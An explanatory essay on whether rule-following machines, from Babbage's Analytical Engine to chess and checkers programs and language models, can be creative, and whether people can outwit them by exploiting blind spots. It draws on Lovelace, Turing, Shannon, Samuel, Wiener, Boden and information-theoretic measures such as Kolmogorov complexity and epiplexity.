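# Can rule-following machines be creative, and can people outwit them by exploiting their fixed programming?

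## What do "rule-following", "creative" and "outwit" mean here?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out exactly. People have long drawn two conclusions from this. The first is that such a machine cannot create anything, because whatever it produces must already have been in the instructions. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, could do only what people know how to order it to do. The second is that people can always beat a machine eventually by steering it into a situation its programmers did not foresee. People have applied both ideas to computers from the first chess programs to today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both ideas depend on the phrase "follows rules", which can mean several different things.

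### Three levels of rule-following

The processor's instructions are the lowest level of rules a computer follows. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared them to the book of fixed rules used by human computers, clerks who did calculations and had "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". A digital computer stores its instructions in part of its memory instead of a book. Turing's sample instruction, 6809430217, tells the machine to add the number stored in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 stands for addition. Other instructions make the next step depend on an earlier result. Every digital computer follows rules in this sense whatever program it is running, so following them does not distinguish an inventive program from a dull one.

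Some systems also have a training procedure above it, a set of instructions that people wrote for adjusting the system in response to data or experience. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mostly from such training rather than from rules a person wrote. Behaviour here means the pattern of which moves or words the system produces in which circumstances. In some systems a person wrote that pattern down in advance, but not in all. The following three systems show the range.

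A noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) program of the kind that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in 1972 goes down a list of moves and plays the first one that applies: complete a line of three; block the opponent's line; make a fork, meaning two threats at once; stop the opponent's fork; take the centre; take the corner opposite the opponent's; take any empty corner; take a side. A person wrote nearly all of its behaviour directly, with no training procedure. The game has only 765 essentially different positions, so a patient author could check the program's reply in every one.

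Chess is different, even when a person still writes every line of the program. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out a design with two hand-written parts. The scoring function gives any position $P$ a number:

$$f(P) = \Delta_{\text{material}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak pawns}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{mobility}} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's total minus Black's. For material, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king counts 200, more than all the other pieces combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. The weak pawns are the doubled, backward and isolated ones, and mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon thought a real program should include, and he called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The other part is a search. The machine lists its own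 moves and the opponent's replies to each, and scores the resulting positions. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, and plays the move whose worst case is best. In Shannon's small example, three moves have worst cases of +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the first. Programmers call this method minimax, and it extends to any number of moves ahead.

A person wrote the scoring function and the search, but nobody wrote the moves. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion positions, and Shannon estimated the number of variations in a whole game at $10^{120}$. The designer could in principle work out by hand what the machine will play, but it would take too long in practice. Shannon thought that a machine given as much time per move as its designer might well play better than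 the designer.

The gap between what people wrote and what the system does is much wider with a language model. Engineers specify the layout of a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and write the procedure that trains it. The network's weights are billions of numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In its main phase, training runs the network on a large amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Nobody chooses the individual weights or writes rules for adding numbers or rhyming.

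The network still ends up with procedures for both arithmetic and rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers traced the internal computations of one of their own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network ran two computations side by side, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside. When writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the network represented the word "rabbit" before producing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended in "green". These interventions show that the early representation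 shaped the line and did not merely accompany it. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

Turing distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that someone can act on and be aware of, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are regularities, such as a man squeaking if you pinch him. Turing used the distinction against people who argued that humans cannot be machines because no rulebook covers everything they do, but it also applies to software. The noughts-and-crosses program runs on rules of conduct, which its author could read out. A language model has laws of behaviour, in that its weights and input determine what it computes, but no one has a rulebook for it. At the level of the processor, a language model does only follow its programming,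 but that tells you very little about what it will write.

### Fixed, random and retrained

A fixed program here means a set of instructions, or a trained network's weights, that does not change while the system is in use. Most chatbots are fixed in this sense. Their answers may shift during a conversation because the conversation so far is part of the input. Some products also save notes from earlier sessions and feed them back in as text, but neither process changes the weights.

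A machine with fixed programming can still give different answers to the same question. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every candidate next word or word fragment, and a separate routine draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw keeps to the likeliest candidates. Turing described computers with a "random element", an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He observed that an onlooker cannot normally tell whether a machine has one, because using the digits of pi would produce a similar effect. In game theory, a pure strategy always makes the same move in the same position, while a mixed strategy involves chance. A mixed strategy can be as fixed as a pure one, because the rule for using chance stays the same even when the moves vary.

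Retraining can change a machine's behaviour between uses. Shannon thought the chief weakness of his chess design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested adding a higher-level program that would adjust the coefficients of the scoring function according to the results of past games. In 1961 Donald Michie built a similar system for noughts and crosses out of 304 matchboxes, each representing one layout of the board. After each game, his scheme made the moves that had led to a win more likely and those that had led to a loss less likely. Companies change a language model's behaviour in a comparable way when they release a new version, but at longer intervals.

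Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which are only temporarily valid, while the rules for changing them stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. We can therefore always describe a learning machine as following fixed rules if we describe it in terms of its training procedure. But we can't predict from that description alone what the machine will do next week, because that also depends on what happens to it in the meantime.

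### Creative

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to whoever produced it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because Shakespeare had it first. The distinction matters for machines because a program may rediscover, unaided, something that has long been in textbooks.

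Boden also separates three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to a solar system. Exploration moves around inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules always allowed but nobody had noticed. Transformation changes the rules of the space, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the case of benzene: as long as chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, nobody could propose a ring, and when August Kekulé did, a whole new branch of chemistry opened up. (Boden calls him Friedrich, his first name.)

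Some spaces have more left to explore than others. Boden points out that players have made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, while chess is finite but astronomically large. A noughts-and-crosses program can't find anything new, however clever its author, but a chess program can. So can AARON, a program by the painter Harold Cohen that draws and colours pictures within a style he laid down. Cohen rated himself a first-class colourist and the program a world-class one.

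The line between exploring and transforming is blurry. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and Boden concedes that someone has to judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. People can therefore disagree about whether any machine has managed transformation. Boden also leaves aside whether a computer could "really" be creative, which she treats as a philosophical question without a clear answer. The working definition concerns only the output, not consciousness or who deserves the credit.

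People tend to forget that creative work must be valuable as well as new. A machine can produce endless novelty by shuffling words, but almost none of it is worth keeping, so something or someone has to select what is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate phrases in short passages of fiction, some by people and some by language models, and gathered 8,618 ratings. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it original and also found that it made sense, both by itself and in context. The researchers compared the ratings with how rare each phrase's wording was in a body of text of several trillion words or word fragments. Phrases with rarer wording were more likely to be rated creative, but even among the rarest quarter, about 91% of ratings fell short of creative. A high figure is to be expected because originality is scarce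 in fiction generally, but it still shows that new wording alone isn't enough to make a phrase creative.

### Outwit

Shannon saw a practical problem in a chess machine that always makes the same move in the same position. An opponent who beats it once can play the same moves again and win every time, perhaps because the line leads to one position in which the machine chooses very badly. That scenario contains the terms needed for the second question. A blind spot is a class of situations in which a system fails although it performs well elsewhere. An exploit is a repeatable way of making it fail to one's own advantage. To outwit an opponent is to win by using a flaw in its way of deciding, as opposed to being stronger at the task. Someone who simply sees further ahead in chess outplays the machine. Someone who replays last week's winning line outwits it, and may be much the weaker player.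 (Game theorists have a measure, exploitability, for how much an opponent who knows a strategy can gain against it.)

Shannon's remedy was to have the machine pick at random among moves that score nearly the same. This doesn't help if the scoring function rates the losing move well above the alternatives, because the machine will keep choosing it. Unpredictability alone doesn't make a machine play well. Shannon played a few games against a strategy that picked legal moves entirely at random, and usually checkmated it in four or five moves.

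Following fixed rules doesn't by itself make a machine exploitable. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. An opponent doesn't need to predict everything a machine will do, because one line of play that beats it every time is enough, but such a line has to exist and someone has to find it.

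In some games a machine can play without any flaw to exploit, and the machines that do so are among the least creative. Even someone who knows all the rules of a correct noughts-and-crosses program can do no better than draw against it. Shannon mentions a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play king and rook against a lone king, which forced checkmate however its human opponent defended. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can work out who should win by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, with a single one in the middle column, so the right move is to take two matches from the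 pile of three, which makes every count even. Westinghouse built and exhibited a machine that played this way. A perfect opponent who starts from a winning position will still beat it, but by playing correctly rather than by exploiting a flaw in its method.

A system can be inventive and still have blind spots. Shannon expected the chess machine to play "brilliantly" within its limits, giving up a queen whenever its search found that the sacrifice led to checkmate, yet an opponent might beat the same machine repeatedly with one memorised line. Language models are similarly uneven. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, general-purpose models could excel in complex work and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Particular failures may disappear with the next release, and an opponent can exploit one only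 if they can trigger it and gain from it.

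## Why would a machine be unable to originate anything?

The objection began as a caution from Lovelace, who was otherwise enthusiastic about Babbage's Analytical Engine. In *Notes by the Translator*, she commented on an article she had translated from French, in which L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, wrote about the engine. She thought that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then underrate it once it disappoints them, and she wanted to prevent both.

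### What Lovelace wrote

Punched cards would have controlled which operations the Analytical Engine performed and in what order, with the numbers entered separately. The idea came from the Jacquard loom, which used cards to weave patterns. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical relation or truth, and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

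Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to be more than a very fast clerk. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and somebody had to work out its starting numbers by hand. The Analytical Engine needed only the series of operations, so it could solve a formula that nobody had worked through. She thought this might be enormously valuable, because some quantities take so much labour to calculate that people rarely get them right. In her example, astronomers had several times calculated about 295 coefficients for disturbances in the moon's orbit, and the results agreed exactly for only 101. For fourteen, the results differed even in sign.

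Her last worked example was a set of cards for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. In her notation they are $B_1, B_3, B_5$ and so on, and for every whole number $n$ they satisfy

$$0 = -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2n-1}{2n+1} + B_1\,\frac{2n}{2} + B_3\,\frac{2n(2n-1)(2n-2)}{2\cdot 3\cdot 4} + \dots + B_{2n-1}$$

With $n=1$ this reduces to $-\frac{1}{6} + B_1 = 0$, so $B_1$ is $\frac{1}{6}$. With $n=2$ it becomes $-\frac{3}{10} + 2B_1 + B_3 = 0$, and since the engine already has $B_1$, it can calculate $B_3$ as $-\frac{1}{30}$. It then sets $n$ to 3 and repeats the same operations on new numbers, continuing this way for as long as it runs. Whoever punched the cards would have to understand the equation but wouldn't have to know any of the answers.

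Lovelace also wrote that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length and complexity if someone could express the relations between musical notes in terms it could work with. She thought people might also make up arbitrary laws for series, set the engine to work on them, and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that these results would be more than a philosophical amusement.

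She also expected the engine to benefit science indirectly. People would have to rearrange mathematical truths and formulae into a form the engine could use, and in doing so they would see the subject in a new light and study it more deeply. She admitted that this was somewhat speculative. Any new insight would come to the people doing the rearranging.

Lovelace thought the engine could produce new results and possibly new music, but still denied that it could originate anything. She didn't define "originate", but her remark about anticipating truths suggests she meant something like seeing that a relation might hold, or is worth looking for, before any calculation has shown it.

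### From "ordered" to "foreseen"

Read literally, Lovelace's sentence about orders describes what the engine can do. The word "only" came later. Turing restated her objection as the claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do, and the popular version has kept that form. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the common belief that a computer just has to obey its commands, "without any idea of what's happening". Lovelace never set out her view as a proof, but the popular argument goes roughly like this:

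1. A machine does what its program orders and nothing else.
2. People wrote the program.
3. So the machine does only what people ordered.
4. People foresee what they order.
5. So the machine does only what people foresaw.
6. To originate something is to produce what nobody foresaw.
7. So the machine originates nothing.

The first three steps hold for the Analytical Engine. The argument goes wrong at step 4, because "order" can refer to a procedure or to a result. Someone who tells the engine to work through Lovelace's equation has ordered a procedure. In a sense they have also ordered the resulting number, but they need not know what it will be. If the engine runs long enough, it will print a Bernoulli number that nobody has ever calculated. The argument treats "does what it is ordered" as if it meant "does only what its makers foresaw", but the first doesn't imply the second. For learned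 systems, step 2 is also doubtful, because people write the training procedure but not the weights.

A defender can repair the argument by leaving foresight out of it. They could make a claim about information, that the orders already contained the results whether or not anybody saw them. Or they could claim that originating something requires purposes or understanding of one's own. Either way, they give up the claim that a machine can't produce anything its makers didn't expect.

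### Turing's replies

In 1950 Turing gave several answers of unequal strength. In one, he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark didn't rule out machines that learn or "think for themselves"; she just had no evidence that the machines of her day could do so. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could in principle have done so too. This doesn't show that any computer can, but it does mean that Lovelace can't have been right about her kind of machine and wrong about ours.

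Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. If getting material from outside disqualifies a machine, it disqualifies people too, so anyone who raises the objection needs a standard that an educated person could pass. This reply doesn't show that machines are original.

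Turing preferred to answer a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him very often, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected a critic to reply that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit. He thought the same would be true of a surprise that came from a person or a book. He blamed the objection on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. It is the same mistake to suppose that people foresee everything that will follow from their instructions.

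Turing relied a good deal on this reply. In a BBC broadcast the following year, he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its makers hadn't anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it.

The philosopher and legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise and that Turing changed the subject. A rainbow can surprise us without having originated anything, while a friend may come up with an original theorem and surprise nobody who knows her. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, in which we have merely miscalculated, from those that make us revise our understanding of something. Turing's surprises about voltages are trivial. She seems clearly right that surprise and originality can each occur without the other. Turing's experience refutes the claim that people foresee whatever a machine does, but it can't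 show that a machine originates anything.

Turing's better reply concerned learning, and he introduced it with an analogy. Suppose a machine responds to an idea and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared this to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, that is below its critical size. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them. A few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

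If each idea in this image leads on average to $r$ further ideas, then one idea from outside produces $1 + r + r^2 + \dots$ ideas in all, counting itself. When $r$ is 0.5 the total is 2, and when $r$ is 0.9 it is 10. Once $r$ reaches 1 the expected total has no limit. On this picture, how many ideas a mind or machine develops from the first one matters more than whether the first one came from someone else. Turing didn't claim that this was an argument, and described it and a companion analogy as "recitations tending to produce belief".

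Turing proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. He had tried this himself and had taught a machine a few things, though by methods too unorthodox for him to count it as a real success. Someone programming an ordinary calculation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. Turing therefore thought it strange to say, as Lovelace's objection does, that such a machine can do only what we know how to order. He had almost no results to support this in 1950, but there was a good example nine years later.

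### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

According to the obituary *Arthur Samuel*, Samuel, who worked at IBM, did the best work from 1949 to the late 1960s on making computers learn from experience, using the game of checkers (draughts). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that used minimax search with a scoring formula, as Shannon had proposed for chess, but unlike Shannon's design, it also learned.

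In the simplest form of learning, by rote, the program stored the positions it had met in play and the scores it had worked out for them. If it was looking three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already rested on a three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead, and it stored the new, deeper score for later games. In other experiments, Samuel had the program choose the terms of its scoring formula and adjust their weights. It could also play against itself, which he found especially useful early in learning.

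Samuel gave the program fairly little. It had the rules, a list of features of a position that people thought might matter, and what he called a sense of direction. A player with two kings against one can win from almost any position, so a program that checks only whether it is winning may move around forever without finishing the game. Samuel made each score shrink slightly with every move needed to reach the position, so that the program favoured quick wins and slow losses. The list of features was redundant and incomplete, and he didn't specify how much each feature counted or even whether it was good or bad. He also chose not to supply standard openings. The program learned to play better than Samuel in only eight or ten hours of playing time.

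The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, thought that such programs disproved the objection. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People who had played against them said that they showed originality in their unforeseen tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. He found them clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy with a nearly empty board as with a full one.

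Wiener also observed that a program with a fixed scoring formula seems rigid to its opponents, but if it adjusts the formula based on its wins and losses, tricks that used to beat it may stop working. He also noticed that people took comfort in the belief he was attacking, that a machine gives out only what we put in, because such a machine would seem bound to stay under our control. He accepted that we may eventually be able to understand any machine we build, but doubted that we would always do so in time.

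Samuel disagreed with him in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that was not put in, except for the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

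It is odd that Samuel held this view, since his program could outplay him, but his own paper contains a good illustration of what he probably meant. Samuel chose the program's goal, and the program would have pursued the opposite goal equally well. One of the main terms in its scoring formula was the difference in pieces, and Samuel himself decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that.

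Samuel didn't supply the program's skill, however. He did not know the right weights and could not play as well as the program came to play, so he put these things in only in the sense that he put in a procedure for finding them. Samuel seems to have been thinking mainly of aims, and Wiener of abilities, and each has a good case on his own terms. Whether a machine can produce something new depends on its abilities, and there the checkers program supports Wiener. Samuel's point matters more for deciding who is responsible for what a machine does.

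His closing dilemma is weaker. As Turing's remark about education suggests, people get many of their aims from parents and teachers. One can accept that without thinking the will is an illusion.

The program was also less impressive than its reputation suggested. It beat its own author, but he may not have been a strong player. In 1962 it won a game in a publicized match against a player named Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts that people exaggerated this single win over time, and that the false impression that computers had solved checkers led researchers largely to ignore the game for over 25 years. Still, one modest counterexample is enough to refute the objection that machines can never go beyond what their makers put in.

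Samuel doesn't appear to have changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on another of Wiener's papers, approving of it as level-headed in contrast to the article in *Science*. He acknowledged that computers were doing, or would soon do, many tasks that people had thought of as their own, but he still referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

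### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, was inadequate because a machine might pass it by mindlessly following a rulebook. As Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, sets out their conditions, an artificial agent $a$ with a designer $d$ passes if

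1. $a$ produces an output $o$;
2. $o$ results from processes that $a$ could repeat;
3. $d$ cannot explain how $a$ produced $o$.

Repeatability rules out flukes, much as Samuel set aside malfunctions. The designer's inability to explain the output is meant to show that the output did not simply come from the designer. If a machine does only what its makers foresaw, they should be able to explain everything it does.

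This was a demanding condition for hand-written programs, whose programmers could often trace an output to specific lines of code. Trained networks meet it easily. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, had to trace the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku to learn how it added two numbers. Read literally, the test would let a language model pass with almost anything it writes, including a routine email or a wrong sum, because the three conditions don't require the output to be new or good.

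Engineers could arguably explain these outputs as random draws from probabilities that training produced, but if that counts as an explanation, no language model can ever pass, whatever it writes. An intermediate standard of explanation might let a remarkable poem pass and exclude the routine email, but the three conditions don't include one.

The test also makes originality depend on what the designer happens to know. If researchers learned to trace networks completely, the same poem that passed last year would fail this year. We don't deny a composer credit for a change of key because she can explain exactly how she arrived at it. Similarly, a program that its author understands perfectly might still find a proof that no mathematician had thought of. So a designer's inability to explain an output doesn't seem a fair criterion of originality, though it is good evidence that the designer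 didn't foresee the output in detail.

Mark Riedl's 2014 version drops the explanation. As Gajewska describes it, a judge chooses a type of artefact and some criteria for it in ordinary language, and a referee confirms that the request is realistic for an average person. The machine passes if the judge is satisfied with the result. A judge might ask for a sonnet about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark. This test is clearer but measures something different, since an average person can satisfy such a request without being especially original.

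Gajewska's own experiment bears even less on Lovelace's question. She asked 46 Polish master's students of cognitive or computer science to tell people's paintings from images by DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the generated images about as highly as the paintings for their looks. She took most of the generated images from OpenAI's social media posts to ensure high quality, so the result is weak evidence about the system's typical output. One of the images was a reworking of Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, which wouldn't become original if someone mistook it for a person's work.

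### A defence that doesn't rely on foresight

Delacroix thinks Lovelace is still right, even about learning machines. On her account, originating something means challenging expectations one shares with other people, in a way those people can still follow. This requires some grasp of what others expect and why. The result must also start a new practice or way of thinking.

Delacroix applies this to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which in 2016 played a move that experts hadn't considered. She accepts that the move changed their understanding of the game. But the rules had always allowed it, and the program wasn't trying to challenge anyone's assumptions. In her view, the experts, not the program, originated something when they saw what the move meant.

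Part of this argument would also rule out human originality. Every move by a human professional is one that the rules allow, and every theorem follows from axioms, yet we credit players and mathematicians with originality. The stronger part of the argument is that a human player can know which assumptions a move challenges. In 2021, Delacroix judged that AI systems were far from having such interpretive abilities. That is harder to judge now that language models can describe the conventions of a genre and break one on request, although they may do so without interpreting anything in her sense.

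Delacroix's defence concerns what it takes to originate something, and it leaves open what machines can produce. AlphaGo's move was new, surprised the experts and was good, so it meets Boden's definition of creativity. Knowing that the program hadn't originated the move in Delacroix's sense would not have helped its opponent.

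## Can a program give out more than was put into it?

The informational version of Lovelace's objection is that a program's results were already in its instructions. The biologist Peter Medawar turned this into a general law in *The Limits of Science* (1984). As reproduced in LearnTheBible's *Law of Conservation of Information*, the law is that neither thinking nor any "computer-programmable operation" can add information to the premises it starts from. Mathematicians have proved exact versions of this claim, but it's less clear that their proofs cover the kind of information that matters here.

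### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the definition to work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because, as Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains, the program needs little more than the number 1,000,000. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

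Suppose a program $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. Take the shortest program that prints $x$, add $f$, and add a fixed instruction of length $c$ to run $f$ on the result. The combination prints $f(x)$, so the shortest program for $f(x)$ can't be longer than that:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

To print the first million Bernoulli numbers, a program needs only Lovelace's procedure for computing them and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. The printout would fill a library, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of a few pages of instructions.

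Shannon's theory of information, which measures how far a message reduces uncertainty, has a similar result called the data-processing inequality. If you use only the data you have about a source, no processing, fixed or random, can increase the information they contain about it. Software can make a blurred photograph of a number plate look sharp, but if the blur has made a 3 identical to an 8, you can't tell from the sharpened picture which it was.

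These results restrict systems that start with very little input. They matter little in practice for a language model trained on trillions of words, because training data and random draws both count as input, which makes the bound very high. High complexity also isn't a sign of quality, since a sequence of coin tosses has more of it than any novel of the same length.

### What follows and what anyone knows

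Neither result accounts for the time a computation takes. A short program counts as a description of its output even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Shannon's measure likewise assigns zero uncertainty to anything that follows from what a person has been told. Turing complained about this assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

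Multiplying the primes 71 and 113 gives 8,023. Someone told only that 8,023 is the product of two primes has, by Shannon's measure, no uncertainty left about which primes they are, because only one pair fits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the pair, given the product, is also tiny, because a short program can divide the product by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder. But the person still doesn't know the factors. Finding them this way takes 20 divisions, by the primes from 2 to 71, whereas computing the product takes one multiplication.

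A computer can still multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but finding them from their product by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than $10^{296}$ divisions. Much better methods exist, but no publicly known one would finish in a reasonable time on today's computers, and some widely used encryption relies on this. Someone who obtained the factors could read previously unreadable messages, yet by both measures they would have gained almost nothing.

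### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Imagine sending someone a large set of data as cheaply as possible. You can first send a program that predicts the data, and then send whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program may pay for itself by leaving less to send afterwards. You may use only programs that run within a time limit $T$, and you choose the one with the smallest total cost:

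$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ once the receiver has the program. For the program that minimizes the sum, the length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that observer.

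An endless alternation of 0s and 1s has almost no entropy or epiplexity. Coin tosses have a great deal of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that gives every outcome the same chance. Encryption software can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. These contain only 256 bits of information for an observer with unlimited computing power, but if the method is secure, an observer with limited computing power sees nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure. So a deterministic program can increase information in this sense, although here it produces only noise.

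It can also produce structure, as Finzi and colleagues found with elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 256 rules. Rule 30's eight outputs are 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells read 100, 011, 010 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0.

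The researchers ran rules 15, 30 and 54 for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps move the pattern 48 places along. The networks learned this quickly, and the data had little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. With rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the data had maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they got more computing time, and the data had a medium amount of time-bounded entropy and a lot of epiplexity.

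All three rules are eight bits long and ran for the same number of steps, so the Kolmogorov bound is the same for each. The bound therefore does not show that one of them produces far more to learn than the others.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can search through all possible programs. The simpler method takes the area between a network's prediction error during training and its final error. A stricter one trains a second network on the outputs of the first and adds up how far the two differ during training. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures how much structure is available, not what it takes to learn it.

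In another experiment with rule 54, some networks wrote out the intermediate rows, while others went straight to the last one. With little computing time, the networks that went straight to the last row did better. They had probably learned about gliders, patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computing time, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. These networks had probably found the rule and were simply applying it, so they had less to learn than the networks with little computing time.

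A predictor may even need a method that the program generating the data doesn't contain. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever: the reader of a murder mystery has to work out who did it, though the author may have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterwards. In a small version of this, a program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers showed networks the sequence but only part of the table. The networks learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the symbols so far, which the generating program never has to do. Measured epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

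### Where did AlphaZero's knowledge come from?

AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against copies of itself (self-play), without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is also a short program. Yet training produced a network with tens of millions of weights that played better than any person and contained knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. They ask where all of this came from.

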